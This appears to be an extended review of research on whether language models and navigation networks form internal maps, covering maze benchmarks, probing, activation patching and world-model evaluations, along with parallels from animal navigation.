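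But GPT-5.2 could barely read headings from images, and a model that cannot see that a sofa has turned has no new evidence. Guessing afresh each time would repeat the old heading in about 25% of cases, so random guessing doesn't explain the 68.9%. A fixed habit, such as writing "north" whenever the model is unsure, could explain it. Liao et al. (2026) argue more generally in *SpaMEM* that researchers often confuse perception errors with memory failures, and that perception is frequently the main problem.

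As a control, a second copy of the model with no record of the first visit could explore the changed rooms and write down the headings. If it also gave the old heading about 69% of the time, memory of the first visit would not explain those answers. Zhang and colleagues included the changed rooms in the scenes they released, so other researchers could run this test.

The position results are better evidence of inertia, because GPT-5.2 can read positions from images fairly well. Its average of 34.7% suggests that its answers lean somewhat towards the old positions, though random errors alone can produce a score above zero. Gemini's 14.4% is only slightly higher than GPT-5.2's 12.5% in text.

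*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) gave models a written memory of an 8×8 grid, so the test did not depend on what they could remember themselves. Each line of the memory said whether one cell was safe ice or a dangerous hole. The researchers then changed some cells, showed the models the whole current grid, and asked which lines were out of date. When the current grid was given as text, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5.1 each averaged an F1 above 0.88. When it was given as a picture, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 0.887, but Claude's score dropped by about 0.13, GPT-4o's dropped by about 0.60, and GLM-5.1's fell to 0.067.

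GLM-5.1 marked a "safe" line as out of date 5.0% of the time when the cell was safe and 4.5% of the time when it was a hole, so the picture had almost no effect on its answers. The memory was in the prompt throughout, and the model only had to compare it with the picture. Qwen's score shows that the pictures were readable and that not all models with image input have this weakness.

Sun and Zhang also found a kind of inertia in text, where the models had no trouble reading the evidence. They had the models walk to a goal on the changed grid. When about nine of the 64 cells had changed, in clusters, GPT-4o fell into a hole in 74.4% of the games with the outdated memory in its prompt and in 28.0% without any memory, although it could see the current grid in both cases. When asked directly, GPT-4o could identify most of the outdated lines, so being able to notice a conflict did not ensure that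 it would act on it. The effect was much smaller for Qwen3.6-Plus, which fell into a hole in 12% of games with the outdated memory and 8% without any. The researchers supplied these memories, so a model may have treated them as instructions to trust, which it would have less reason to do with its own notes.

Beliefs can also lag behind much more recent events. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) tracked what agents believed before an action, just after it, and after seeing the result. In the cases it examined, the agents formed a strong but wrong belief about what their action had done, and changed it only slightly after seeing a result that contradicted it.

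### Written maps from newer models

There appear to be no published *Theory of Space* results for models later than the six in the original study. The project's website and a plain-language account by the Stanford AI Lab cover the same six. Models improved quickly at reading mazes from pictures during 2026, so the image scores are probably out of date.

The closest test of current models is *SpatialScout-V2* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026), which had models explore photographs of 100 real homes and submit three-dimensional coordinates for 3,171 objects. The models chose where to stand and which way to look, within a limit of 120 turns. They were given the camera's exact position and a tool that calculated a point's location once they had marked it in two or more photographs.

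A program scores each coordinate by placing a box of the object's true size there and dividing the space it shares with the real box by the total space the two boxes cover. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average overlap, at 22.5%. GPT-6 Astra averaged 15.5% over all the objects and 21.7% over those for which it submitted coordinates.

The measure is strict. If a cabinet is 60 centimetres wide and the model places it 20 centimetres too far to the left, the two boxes share 40 of the 80 centimetres they cover, so the overlap is 50%. Opus's overlap was above 50% for 18.4% of the objects and above zero for 66.2%. In *Theory of Space*, an answer that is off by a whole cell can still get most of the marks. Opus's 22.5% is therefore not evidence that it maps worse than GPT-5.2, whose positions scored 42.0%.

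SpatialScout-V2 also shows less about how a map develops. The models could submit and revise coordinates at any time, but judging by the breakdown of its actions, Opus made only about 1.7 submissions for every time it finished a home, while GPT-6 Astra made about 4.4. Opus evidently used the submission tool to hand in results, not to keep a running map.

### Whether it is the model's own map

Zhang and colleagues ran two checks of how the written map in *Theory of Space* relates to whatever the model uses to answer questions. They first supplied the true map in the same data format. Scores rose to about 95% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini, in text and with images, so the format can hold nearly everything the questions require, and both models can use a good map when they have one. In text, GPT-5.2 scored only about five points higher with the true map than with Strategist's observations. With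 images, it scored 38 points higher with the true map than with Scout's observations, so most of the difficulty there lies in turning pictures into a layout.

Zhang and colleagues then told each model to write out its own map before answering, which slightly lowered the scores. They infer that a model's hidden belief is richer or more accurate than the map it writes, and they call the difference an externalization gap.

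The human results give some support to the idea that someone can understand a place well but still write a poor map of it. In the text version, the three human participants scored 100% for mental rotation but only 66.6% for listing coordinates, below both GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The two tasks use different scoring rules, so the contrast is only suggestive.

The same result would occur if the model had no complete map and made one up only when asked. To answer a question about the lamp and the sofa, the model needs only the relation between those two objects. It can look up the relevant observations and combine them when the question arrives, much as Qin and colleagues found that language models combine stored links between pairs. To write the map, it must place all twelve objects in one frame, with a heading for each, which creates many more chances for error. If it then answers from its faulty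 map, it will do worse than if it had gone back to its observations.

The check cannot separate these explanations, partly because the models that answered "directly" could still reason first and may have sketched as much of a map as they needed. The experiment therefore compares requiring a full map with letting the model choose how to work out its answer.

Writing a map first may be more useful for small models. *MindCube* (2025) tested the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on questions about a scene shown from a few viewpoints. In some conditions, the model had to produce a map before answering. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper as showing that predicting a layout improves such answers. Producing the map adds reasoning steps for a model that would otherwise answer immediately, whereas GPT-5.2 already reasons before it answers.

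The last piece of evidence is that better maps go with better answers. In text, the correlation between map correctness and question scores is 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.47 for Gemini; with images, it is 0.57 and 0.65. Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share between 17% and 42% of their variation. Zhang and colleagues treat the written map as a useful diagnostic and acknowledge that correlation is not causation. Some correlation would arise even if the model never consulted a map, because failing to find an object or misreading it in a picture causes errors in both the map and the answers.

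Matching errors would be more convincing evidence, as they are with linked questions. If a model's map wrongly puts the lamp west of the sofa, and the model also answers "west" when asked about the lamp, the map and the answer probably share a source. *Theory of Space* collects maps and answers, so the data should exist, but the paper reports only how good each was.

Even matching errors could come from misreading the same observation twice. Finding out whether a model holds a layout before anyone asks for it requires examining its internal activity. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) gives some support to the idea that a model's hidden belief is richer than the map it writes down. It found that spatial information was partly readable in the middle layers of language models and much less so in the final ones.

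## Looking for maps in a model's internal activity

A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer in turn revises these lists, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. These lists make up the model's internal activity, so anything it has worked out about a maze from the prompt must be somewhere in them.

### Reading a wall from a list of numbers

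A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a quantity, such as position, from this activity. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight and add the results. To build a probe that detects a wall on the east side of a particular cell, a researcher records a model's activity on thousands of mazes and adjusts the weights until the sum is above 0.5 when the wall is there and below 0.5 when it isn't. The researcher then tests the probe on mazes that weren't used to set the weights.

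Suppose that the activity has only three numbers and the weights are (0.5, 0.7, −0.1). Two mazes might give:

activity (0.2, 1.1, −0.4): 0.10 + 0.77 + 0.04 = 0.91, so there is a wall

activity (0.9, −0.3, 0.6): 0.45 − 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.18, so there is no wall

With one probe for each side of each cell, the researcher can draw the whole maze.

A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information. If a prompt mentions that the treasure chest is green, a probe can probably read the colour from the model's activity while the model is choosing between left and right, even though the colour is irrelevant to the move. A more powerful probe, such as a small neural network, may also compute an answer that the model never computed.

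To test whether a model uses the information in its internal activity, researchers change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes to match. The crudest method is to set some units to zero. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two mazes that differ in one wall and copy part of the activity from one run into the other. If the model then walks through a wall that is in its input, the copied activity carried information about the wall that the model acts on. In steering, researchers add a pattern of numbers to the activity to push the behaviour in a chosen direction. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), an audit of language models on geometric constraints in design drawings, separates the question of whether activity affects an output from whether it can be used to control that output, because activity that does the first may still be poorly suited to the second.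 An edit that has no effect is hard to interpret, because the model may not use the information or may also hold it somewhere else.

### Networks trained only on mazes

Much of the early work used small networks trained only on mazes. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on text that listed a maze's connections in random order, then the start, the goal and the shortest route. Every cell had its own token. The better of the two networks they examined, nicknamed "jirpy", gave the exact route in 82% of new 6×6 mazes without loops. It reached the goal in 99%, but at least 15% of its routes went through a wall to get there.

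The researchers probed the activity at a single token, the one marking the start of the route. By the second of jirpy's 12 layers, linear probes could reconstruct the maze from this activity with more than 90% accuracy. This score needs a baseline because the outer walls are always present. In a loop-free 6×6 maze, 24 of the 144 cell sides lie on the outer boundary, and 35 of the 60 interior borders are open. Probes that always gave the more common answer for each side would be right about 65% of the time, so jirpy's activity contained a good deal of information about the particular maze.

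Probe accuracy for Jirpy rose most sharply during the same periods of training as its ability to solve mazes. But linear probes could not read a map from some other networks in the study that solved mazes well. Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not alter the networks' internal activity, and they call their evidence that the networks use these maps suggestive but incomplete.

A year later, several of the same researchers ran the missing test in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024). They studied two networks, "Stan" and "Terry", which solved 97% and 94% of their mazes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of numbers as a longer list in which most entries are zero, so that each nonzero entry tends to stand for one thing. In Terry, each connection between two neighbouring cells had its own entry. Stan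 used two entries for each connection, one of which was shared by all connections.

The researchers then switched on the entry for a connection that the maze did not have. Terry often drew its route as if the opening existed, and Stan did so in 35% of cases. Stan could not solve mazes whose written lists contained more connections than those in its training data, but it could sometimes use an extra connection added directly to its activity. Earlier attempts to change a network's route by editing its activity along a linear probe's direction had failed. Spies and colleagues suspect that such an edit also disturbs the entry that all connections share.

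Switching connections off worked less well, and Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Stan's results can't be used to assess this, because the test began with mazes that had an extra opening, and Stan failed on those even with every connection left on. Terry may have recovered the deleted connection from the names of the two cells, which were still in its input.

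These networks use an internal record of which maze cells connect. The input already listed those connections, so the record need not contain coordinates.

### Navigators that cannot see

A transformer can reread its input, so its activity need not work as a memory. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, used an older type of network that carries a fixed set of 3,072 numbers from step to step and cannot reread anything. Their agents moved through simulated copies of real houses in steps of 0.25 metres and turns of 10 degrees. Without sight or touch, the agents received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading relative to the start, so they did not need path integration.

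The agents reached the goal in 95% of trials in new houses. Their average SPL, which weights success by path length, was 62.9 out of 100. They mostly followed walls. When the researchers limited the memory to the latest observation, success fell to almost zero. Performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, so the agents were using information from much earlier in the walk.

To find out what the memory held, the researchers copied it into a second agent after the first had reached the goal. The second agent began at the same starting point as the first and scored 85.0, 22 points higher. But a second agent with an empty memory scored about 72, so the copied memory accounts for only about 13 of those points. The rest may come from the second agent's own training, or from leaving out trials in which the first agent never reached the goal. The memory was just as useful for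 walking from the goal back to the start, and the second agent took shortcuts through places the first had not visited.

The transplant shows that the memory contained something like a layout. It is weaker evidence about how the first agent chose its route, because the second agent had learned to use such memories during its own training.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to use the memory to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The average overlap with the true plan, measured by the same ratio that *SpatialScout-V2* uses for objects, was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network that had followed the same path. Where the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, so the second wall must have come partly from what the decoder had learned about houses.

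Detours were harder to recover from the memory than the rest of the path. The researchers suggest that this partly explains the shortcuts, since a memory in which the detours have faded describes a shorter route. They found no convincing floor plans in the memories of sighted agents, perhaps because sight allows simpler strategies. A network can evidently navigate well without a map that such a decoder can recover.

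### How much the decoder adds

The corridor walls raise the question of how much of a decoded map comes from the network and how much from the decoder. *Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) uses two different probes to read the same memory in FloWM, a network that predicts video of coloured blocks sliding around a room. FloWM stores the scene as a 33×33 grid of cells seen from above, with 256 numbers in each cell. It received 70 frames of video, then only the camera's movements for another 70 steps, and the probes had to identify each block's exact cell.

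A linear probe that used one cell at a time found 66% of the blocks outside the camera's view. A neural network probe that could combine information from the whole grid found 89%. For blocks inside the camera's view, both probes scored about 96%. The larger probe had about seven million parameters for each block colour, more than half as many as FloWM itself. McMillen and Yilmaz conclude that the larger probe itself computed part of the position for hidden blocks. They caution that the probes differ in both computing power and how much of the grid they use, so the comparison does not show which of these matters.

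FloWM updates its grid by shifting copies of it at five fixed velocities, none of them diagonal. The larger probe found only 3.5% of the hidden blocks that moved diagonally. Further training of both FloWM and the probe raised this to 11%. A simple tracking program that stored each block's position and velocity as numbers found 93%, although the simulator gave it slightly noisy positions. So a memory can look like a map under familiar conditions but fail when objects move in a new way.

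### Giving a network a two-dimensional memory

A designer can also force a network to use a spatial memory. Potapov's *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (September 2026) turns his maze game into prediction exercises for small networks trained from scratch. In some exercises, the network gets the map and one move and must predict the player's new position. In others, it gets the map and up to eight moves, without the positions in between, or must predict the game's written reply after each move. The test mazes do not appear in the training data.

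Potapov compared an ordinary transformer, one with unstructured extra memory, and one whose memory was laid out in rows and columns like the maze. The table gives the share of final positions each network predicted correctly.

| Maze and number of moves | Ordinary | Shapeless memory | Grid memory, answer can also use the text | Grid memory only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, four moves | 97.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 100% |
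| 4×4, two moves | 95.1% | 88.6% | 97.6% | 100% |
| 3×4 with rivers, two moves | 88.1% | 86.8% | 90.5% | 97.3% |

In the last column, the part of the network that writes the answer has no access to the map or the moves. Everything it needs must pass through the grid memory, so the network must use that memory. The advantage mostly disappeared when the network also had access to the text, which suggests that having a grid available is not enough. The networks differed in size, so the comparison is not exact. Potapov proposes probing the memory and altering individual cells but has not yet reported doing so, and it is unknown whether each memory cell represents the corresponding maze cell.

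### Position in a general language model

Networks trained on mazes would likely benefit from representing them, but general language models are trained on ordinary text. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* notes that few studies of these models' inner workings have looked at space.

Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, tested six Llama 3 models, from one billion to 90 billion parameters, on a 5×5 grid without walls. At each step, the model was given the positions of an agent and a goal and chose one of four moves. Martorell wrote the positions in six ways: as coordinates in a data format, in chess notation, as a grid of symbols, as a grid of words, and in two prose descriptions. The largest model reached the goal in 98% of trials with the data-format coordinates, while random moves succeeded about 10% of the time. The eight-billion-parameter model succeeded in 66% of trials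 with those coordinates but only 30% with the grid of symbols.

Martorell then probed the eight-billion-parameter model. Linear probes could read the grid from every layer, but a probe trained on one format mostly failed on the others. He also looked for single units that behaved the same way in all six formats. None responded to just one square of the grid, the way a place cell in a rat's brain responds to one location. But 448 units tracked the agent's column, 258 tracked its row, and 373 signalled that the agent was at the edge of the grid. Another 286 were associated with whether the chosen move brought the agent closer to the goal, compared with 12 in a shuffled control.

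Silencing those 286 units lowered the success rate from 59% to 55%. This drop could easily be chance, since the intact model had scored 66% in the main experiment with the same format, seven points higher than it did here. Silencing the position units did no harm either. When Martorell tried to silence every unit associated with correct moves in the coordinate format, he had to switch off about 60% of the model, which stopped it from producing coherent answers. The format-independent units therefore reflect real regularities in the activity, but the model does not need them for this task.

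### A blurred map in GPT-OSS

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared a map decoded from a model's activity with the model's moves. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fully visible grids from 7×7 to 15×15. A probe received the model's activity and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted the cell's contents. On 11×11 grids, a small neural-network probe was right 76% of the time and a linear probe 39%. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, but were imprecise about walls. After the model had reasoned in text, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the model's next move became easier to decode.

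On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best ones according to the decoded map, but about 87% were the best ones on the true grid. The decoded map therefore predicted the model's moves less well than the true grid did, which weakens the evidence that the model follows the map. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by counting a move as correct if it suited any of several likely positions for the agent and the goal. Some improvement was inevitable, because each extra position makes more moves count as correct.

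Of the model's moves that were wrong on the true grid, 58% were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the model acting on an inaccurate picture of the grid. A simpler possibility is that the model habitually heads straight for the goal. The decoded maps often miss walls, so such moves would look correct on them whether or not the model used a map.

The patching results were inconclusive. Replacing the activity in one layer, at the tokens where the probes worked, did not change the model's moves. Replacing it in all layers at once changed them, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. Patching the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid to read, and patching the token before the move is close to replacing its decision.

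### Pairwise links or one coordinate system

Qin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about how a general language model organises what it reads. They altered the models' internal activity in several ways and predicted the effect of each change. The models ranged from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. Each text stated two relationships among three people or things, and the model answered a question about a relationship that followed from them. The 14 kinds of task covered family trees, orderings, networks of positive and negative influences, and groups of equivalent things.

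The researchers recorded the activity for two texts and built a "mosaic" by replacing part of the first text's activity with activity from the second. The model then answered questions using the mosaic. For example, one text said that Alice has a daughter, Beth, who has a daughter, Carol. Another said the same of Daisy, Eve and Fiona. The researchers replaced the activity for the first mention of Beth with the activity for Eve. The model treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. If Eve's activity had contained "daughter of Daisy", the model would have named Daisy as her mother. The models must therefore represent the family structure separately from the names.

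The two parts simply add together:

activity(name, role) ≈ part for the name + part for the role

The researchers isolated the difference between two roles by subtracting the activity for a name in one role from the activity for the same name in the other. When they added this difference to the activity for one person in a new text and subtracted it from the activity for another, the model answered as if the two had swapped roles.

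The main experiment tested whether a model combines the relationships while it reads or only when a question comes. It used two texts with the same second clause:

- Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol. (Carol is Alice's granddaughter.)
- Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol. (Carol is Alice's sister.)

The researchers kept the model's activity from the first text up to the semicolon and used its activity from the second text after that. A model that works out each person's place in the family as it reads, as in path integration, would have stored Carol as Alice's sister. A model that stores separate links would join "Alice has daughter Beth" to "Beth has daughter Carol" and answer "granddaughter".

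Across tasks and model families, the models generally gave the answer that fits separate links. The exceptions were mostly in family trees, where the answers shifted towards the second text and sometimes matched it. Some of the activity evidently reflects earlier relationships, but the researchers do not know why the models rely on it only for some questions.

In a final experiment, they edited a few stored associations so that a model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother. No consistent family tree allows both answers. The experiment shows that a model can answer a question and its reverse from separate pieces of stored information, which matters when researchers use linked questions to test for a map.

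None of these tasks involved a maze or a walk, so the idea that language models store places this way is only a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it for long routes. With two links, a model gains little by working out positions in advance. After 50 moves, a model that hadn't done so would have to combine 50 links when asked, whereas keeping a running position takes one small update per move. The models also answered without reasoning in text. Qin and colleagues point out that such reasoning adds new activity that later steps can use, so a model could rebuild its map while using it.

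The same method would work for places. One text could say that the oak is north of the fountain and the bench is east of the oak, and a second text could change only the oak's position, to south of the fountain. The researcher would run the model on the first text but replace its activity on the second clause with the activity from the second text. A model that stores separate links would then place the bench north-east of the fountain, while a model that keeps running coordinates would place it south-east.

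### When the best move is in the activity but the model chooses another

A model can also have the right information about a grid and still move badly. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for this in two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B. On a 5×5 grid, the agent saw only the four neighbouring cells and had 24 steps to reach a goal whose position it was given. All three models often went back and forth between the same cells.

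For the two larger models, linear probes correctly labelled at least 96% of cells as free, blocked or unseen. Always choosing each cell's most common label was right for 61%. For all three models, the probes got the whole map right in 72% to 80% of cases. This shows that the information had reached the last token, where the model begins its answer. The probes did not test whether the models remembered the map, because the program wrote every cell seen so far into the prompt at each step.

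The researchers then probed for the value of each move, which they defined as the negative of the distance left to the goal after the move, treating unseen cells as free. Suppose the agent is at (2,2) and the goal is at (5,2). The agent has already stepped right to (3,2), found obstacles on its other three sides, and come back. Going right again would leave eight moves to the goal, including the way back out, so its value is −8. Going up to (2,3) would leave six, so its value is −6. An agent that simply moves closer to the goal would go right again and loop.

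| Model | Reached the goal | Model chose the best move | Probe picked the best move | Probe right, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 41.4% | 97.9% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.6% | 62.3% | 99.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58.1% | 64.2% | 98.2% | 34.2% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models represent the value of their moves but do not reliably act on it. But the probe was trained on correct answers for 1,200 maps, and it may have combined facts about walls and positions that the model had not combined. It beat a rule based on straight-line grid distance, including where a known obstacle forced a detour, so it was using more information than the goal's direction. Training the same kind of probe directly on the written map would show how much of the calculation a linear probe can do without the model's internal activity.

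Pushing the activity in the direction that the probe reads had little consistent effect on the models' choices. The researchers got better results by comparing pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked, learning how the activity changed along with the decoded distances, and adding that change in later layers. This made the models more likely to choose the best move according to the probe. On 100 new maps, success rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 59% to 68% for the larger one, and from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS. Some of the gain may have come from the program, which also replaced proposed moves into known obstacles or off the grid with the best legal move.

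The edit can therefore influence moves, but the probe determined which move to favour, so the improvement does not show that the models normally calculate such values. The failures resemble those of GPT-5-mini, which never got past the dead-end bays even though a program maintained the map for it.

### Which models outsiders can examine

All of this work requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies do not provide for their strongest closed models. Outsiders can test what GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 5.5 does in a maze, but not whether either holds a map of it. The largest general language model whose activity these studies examined has about 70 billion parameters. Much larger open models exist, but they are expensive to study. Martorell tested models of up to 90 billion parameters on the grid but lacked the memory and computing power to probe any above eight billion.

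Access to internal activity would not be enough to find maps in the strongest models, which solve mazes by reasoning at length. Luo and colleagues recorded the activity just before the model began its reply, and Qin and colleagues' models did not reason in text at all. A model that writes thousands of words before it moves may form its map during that reasoning, and a probe of the prompt alone would miss it.

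## How far a score supports the claim that a model has a map

Outsiders have to judge from behaviour whether the strongest closed models have a map. The common inferences from success to a map and from failure to the lack of one can both be wrong. A model may succeed by a method that needs no map, or it may have a good map and fail at something else the test requires.

### Valid directions and impossible streets

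Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give taxi directions in Manhattan, represented as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The transformers saw no map, only rides written as a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "south-west". One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

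For new pairs of start and destination, between 96% and 99% of the routes used only real streets. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

But making legal moves can be weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game like Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. The researchers therefore looked several moves ahead. We can illustrate this with a 4×4 grid without inner walls, where the agent starts in the south-west corner, (1,1).

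| Moves so far | Agent is now at | Can it go "east, east" next? |
|---|---|---|
| north, east | (2,2) | Yes, to (4,2) |
| east, north | (2,2) | Yes, to (4,2) |
| east, east, north | (3,2) | No, it would leave the grid |

"North, east" and "east, north" end in the same cell, so the same further moves are legal after both. A model that allows "east, east" after only one of them fails the compression test, because it treats that cell as two different places. "East, east, north" ends in a different cell. A model that allows "east, east" from both that cell and (2,2) fails the distinction test, because it does not tell the two cells apart. Checking only the next move would miss this mistake, since all four single moves are legal from both cells.

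The researchers also forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the transformer's move with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

| Result | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Compression (a perfect map scores 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, share of real differences found | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
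| Valid routes with 1% of moves replaced | 69% | 99% |
| With 10% replaced | 8% | 100% |
| With 50% replaced | 0% | 97% |
| With 75% replaced | 0% | 74% |

When the researchers replaced 75% of the moves with the legal move that the transformer ranked lowest, the random-walk transformer's rate fell to 51%.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map that this transformer's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route could not be drawn without one. The map had streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the transformer's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the transformer's mistakes were not just random. They concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the true street map.

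The detour results support this conclusion for the transformer trained on shortest routes, which gave nearly perfect directions but performed poorly when one move in ten was replaced. The conclusion is harder to reconcile with the results for the random-walk transformer, which nearly always gave valid directions even when half its moves were replaced.

The same tests gave a similar result for general language models. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, which here measured whether a model treated two sets of clues alike when they allowed the same seating arrangements.

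### A good map that the model loses its place on

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026) examined the random-walk transformer's internal activity and found a largely accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could identify the taxi's location from this activity at least 90% of the time it was there. They then edited the activity so that it represented the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the transformer chose the correct move from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when the researchers inserted a random intersection instead.

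The transformer also represented the streets, though less reliably. When the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection and then gave the transformer a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of the streets.

The bad routes came mostly from errors in how the transformer represented the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. If the pattern for the current intersection weakens, the pattern for another can become dominant, and the transformer may then choose a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The correct pattern was weakest when the taxi had already made many moves and was still far from its destination. This was rare in training, where a typical ride began nine moves from its destination. The pairs of intersections used for drawing the map were typically 32 moves apart.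 Detours that force the transformer's lowest-ranked move have the same effect, because that move almost always leads away from the destination.

Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of rides from the compression test. The transformer's activity placed both rides at the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When the researchers left the rides unchanged but moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The test therefore measured how hard the rest of the journey was, as well as whether the transformer recognised the place.

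The scoring rule makes this worse. A pair of rides gets no credit if the transformer treats even one continuation differently, and the test samples 30. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of different treatment, half the pairs would fail:

0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50

A transformer can score 0.50 even if it treats nearly 98% of continuations alike. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses an even stricter standard, *soundness*, which a single illegal move anywhere violates.

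Losing its place does not explain all of the transformer's failures. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with detours rose from 63% to 72%, but many failures remained. They also did not find a good map in the other two transformers. In the one trained on shortest routes, only 13% of intersections passed the 90% mark. Vafa and colleagues' tests had ranked the transformers correctly, but could not distinguish a bad map from a good one that the transformer uses badly.

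The training method also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi tests with an ordinary transformer, which scored 0.65 for compression and 85% with detours. Training a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move raised the compression score to 0.71.

### Shortcuts without a layout

Animal researchers have the opposite problem, because an animal that does well may have no map. Bouchekioua, Blaisdell and colleagues (2021) point out in *Spatial inference without a cognitive map* that path integration alone can explain the shortcut rats take in Tolman's sunburst maze, since it gives them the direction of the food.

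They found only three studies that had ruled this out. In one, by Roberts, Cruz and Tremblay (2007), rats learned to run between boxes at the ends of a plus-shaped maze. They first travelled among boxes A, B and D. Later, some ran from B to a new box, C. The experimenters then closed the old alleys, put the rats in D and offered two new alleys. The rats that had run from B to C chose the alley that led to C, although no rat had ever travelled between D and C.

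Simple path integration can't produce this choice, because it needs a journey from D to C to add up. Bouchekioua and colleagues propose that rats store the step from D to B and the step from B to C, and join them at B. Suppose that B is two units south of D, and that C is one unit west and one north of B. Then the step from D to C is

(0,−2) + (−1,1) = (−1,−1),

or one unit west and one south. The rat never needs a layout of the whole maze. The proposal is an explanation after the fact, and its authors suggest a new experiment that could test it against mapping by place cells but do not report running it. They also say that the three studies do not refute cognitive maps.

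Whether the proposal involves a map depends on how "map" is defined. Under the psychologist Randy Gallistel's definition, any mechanism that produces detours and shortcuts through unfamiliar places is a cognitive map. Stored steps would qualify, as they do under the definition used here. Neither stored steps nor the pairwise links that Qin and colleagues found in language models fit Tolman's idea of a single, comprehensive layout.

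Path integration and maps can work together. *Navigation*, a commentary in the journal eLife, notes that mammals can use path integration to update their position on a map they already have. Evidence that an agent adds up its moves therefore doesn't show that it lacks a map.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the term "ascription fallacy" for crediting an artificial system with a natural system's competence merely because their results match. A reader could easily make this mistake if a person and a model scored the same on a shortcut task, since the person may be remembering the layout while the model adds coordinates in text.

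### What a failure can hide

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely behaviour meets that standard in a given test. A student who cheats can do well without knowing the subject, and a nervous student who knows it may still fail. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily apply the distinction to a language model's successes but seldom to its failures.

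Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured one way a test can hide an ability. They gave 13 open models, with one billion to 70 billion parameters, two versions of the same kind of problem. For grammar, they either prompted the model to choose the more grammatical of two sentences or compared the probabilities it assigned to them. For number patterns, they either had the model write the missing digits or compared the probabilities it assigned to a fixed set of answers.

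Models generally scored higher on the less demanding versions, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested, but not for a set of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. When Hu and Frank followed a seven-billion-parameter model through its training, its abilities also showed up earlier on the less demanding versions.

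The effect probably runs in the same direction for current models in mazes, but its size doesn't carry over, because none of these problems was spatial and the models had no training in following instructions. An awkward answer format will tend to exaggerate the difference between small and large models, which is a reason for caution about the maze studies that tested only small, cheap ones.

Reducing a test's incidental demands is different from making the tested task easier. A larger maze is harder in the way the test is supposed to measure, because it requires more search. Replacing a picture with a list changes what the model has to do before it can start. But it isn't always obvious which demands are incidental. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over why language models did much worse on letter patterns in a shuffled alphabet than in the normal one. One group of researchers concluded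 that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the task required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool.

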